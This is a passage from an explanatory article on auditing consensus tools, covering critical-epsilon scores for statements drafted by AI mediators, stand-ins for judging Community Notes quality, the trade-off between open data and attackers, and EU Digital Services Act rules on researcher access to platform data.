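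A statement's critical epsilon measures how seriously it overrides a group, and it depends on the pool of alternatives. In the example, nine of the mediator's 16 drafts were near-copies of the winner. The four opponents preferred the other seven, or 44% of the pool, to the winner. Four people out of ten can block a statement only if they all prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it, so they could not block the winner, and its critical epsilon was 0.

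The auditor now builds a wider pool of 50 drafts from several models, including some written from each resident's perspective. The opponents all prefer 42 of these, or 84%, to the winner. If no other group has a stronger objection, the winner's critical epsilon is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. For the trial proposal, the strongest objection comes from the six supporters. They can block it if they all prefer more than 40% of the pool to it. They all prefer 21 drafts, or 42%, so its critical epsilon is 0.02. The trial proposal was much closer to common ground than the winner, which could not be seen from the mediator's pool.

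These figures are approximate. With 50 drafts, the opponents' 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the auditor's choice of models shapes the pool just as the operator's did. Repeating the test with a pool someone else assembled would show how much that choice affects the results. The work is manageable because residents can test one statement by marking which of the other 49 drafts they prefer to it, without ranking all 50.

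### Judging notes without an answer key

None of these checks establishes whether a published note is good, because nobody has a list of correct answers. Goyal and colleagues observe that any attempt to assign such labels would draw criticism from one or both political camps. They set out four properties that a scoring method should have:

- Its scores settle quickly as ratings arrive.
- Strategic ratings barely move the scores.
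- It can tell informative raters from uninformative ones.
- Its scores approach the notes' true quality as ratings accumulate.

Researchers can test the last property directly only on artificial data. A method could have the other three and still publish the prejudiced note about the minority-language school, so auditors also use stand-ins for quality, though each leaves something out.

| Stand-in | What it measures | Main weakness |
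| --- | --- | --- |
| Population-sampled ratings | Whether contributors chosen by X find a note helpful | Too few per note, and raters can share a mistake |
| Surveys of ordinary users | Whether a note helps or persuades people outside the programme | Expensive, so they cover few notes |
| Professional fact-checks | Whether posts that journalists found false received notes | Journalists choose which posts to check |
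| Expert review | Whether a note is accurate | Covers only subjects with suitable experts |
| Simulated notes | Whether the method recovers a known quality | Depends on the assumptions in the simulation |

In September 2026, Indicator used professional fact-checks to compare Meta with X. Of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and labelled twice as many posts a day as American fact-checkers had under the old arrangement. Indicator's figures and Meta's reply could both be true, because Meta's contributors may be correcting different claims from the ones journalists consider important.

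When a post on X shows no note, an auditor can look up whether anyone proposed one and how people rated it. Without the same data for Instagram, nobody outside Meta can tell whether contributors ignored a claim or disagreed about it.

### Does openness help attackers more than auditors?

Selvam and colleagues note that attackers have far more information about Community Notes than about the recommendation systems of Netflix or Amazon, whose code and data are private. They still argue for keeping the data public, because openness let researchers find the weakness and let X respond before the paper was published. Analysing the data is a negligible part of an attack's cost, and X could not make the analysis much more costly without giving up its commitment to open data.

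Their preferred defence, asking randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, also suits an open system because it works even if attackers know about it. The 48-hour delay helps too, because attackers have to predict the current scores instead of reading them. The delay is a minor problem for auditors except during fast-moving events. For example, a check on election-day notes would come after the vote.

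This argument is somewhat persuasive despite the authors' conflict of interest, because a company that keeps its data secret would struggle to show outsiders that its defences work. But one case in which researchers found a flaw and X responded does not show that researchers usually find flaws before attackers do.

Privacy is a stronger reason for caution in some countries. A public rating history reveals a contributor's likely politics, and a government could try to identify the contributor from the timing and subjects of the ratings. Publishing the scoring code would not expose any contributors. Where ratings are sensitive, Meta could give the full record only to vetted researchers and publish totals by language and topic.

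### Legal routes to the data

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law regulating online platforms, gives researchers rights to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, can ask for access to information that is public on the platform. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for data that platforms keep private.

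Applicants for private data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern serious risks to people in the EU, including harm to elections and public debate. A national regulator decides on each application. Ireland's regulator handles those for X and Meta because both companies have their European headquarters there. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a significant security weakness, and it could use that objection to protect details of its defences against manipulation.

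This route could give researchers data on X that the public files lack, such as evidence that several accounts share an owner or records of how X chose raters. It is less useful for Meta, which does not run its notes programme in the EU. Unless Meta launches it there, researchers would have trouble linking American ratings to a European risk.

The European Commission has had to enforce researchers' access even to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing such access. This affects audits of Community Notes because auditors have to obtain the text of the annotated posts separately.

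Companies also offer access on their own terms. Researchers at universities and nonprofit research bodies can apply to use Meta's Content Library, and they can publish their findings without Meta's approval. But no one could rerun the scoring of notes using posts alone. The United States, the only country where Meta publishes notes, had no federal law comparable to Article 40 at the end of 2025.

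Most AI mediators are far too small for the Digital Services Act to cover. If a council or ministry runs the consultation, freedom-of-information law may give the public access to the prompt and the contract. Under European and British data protection law, participants can request the personal data that an operator holds about them, which probably includes the rankings a model predicted for them. Neither right helps if the operator has deleted the drafts, so a public body that commissions a mediator should contractually require the operator to keep every draft, prompt and ballot.
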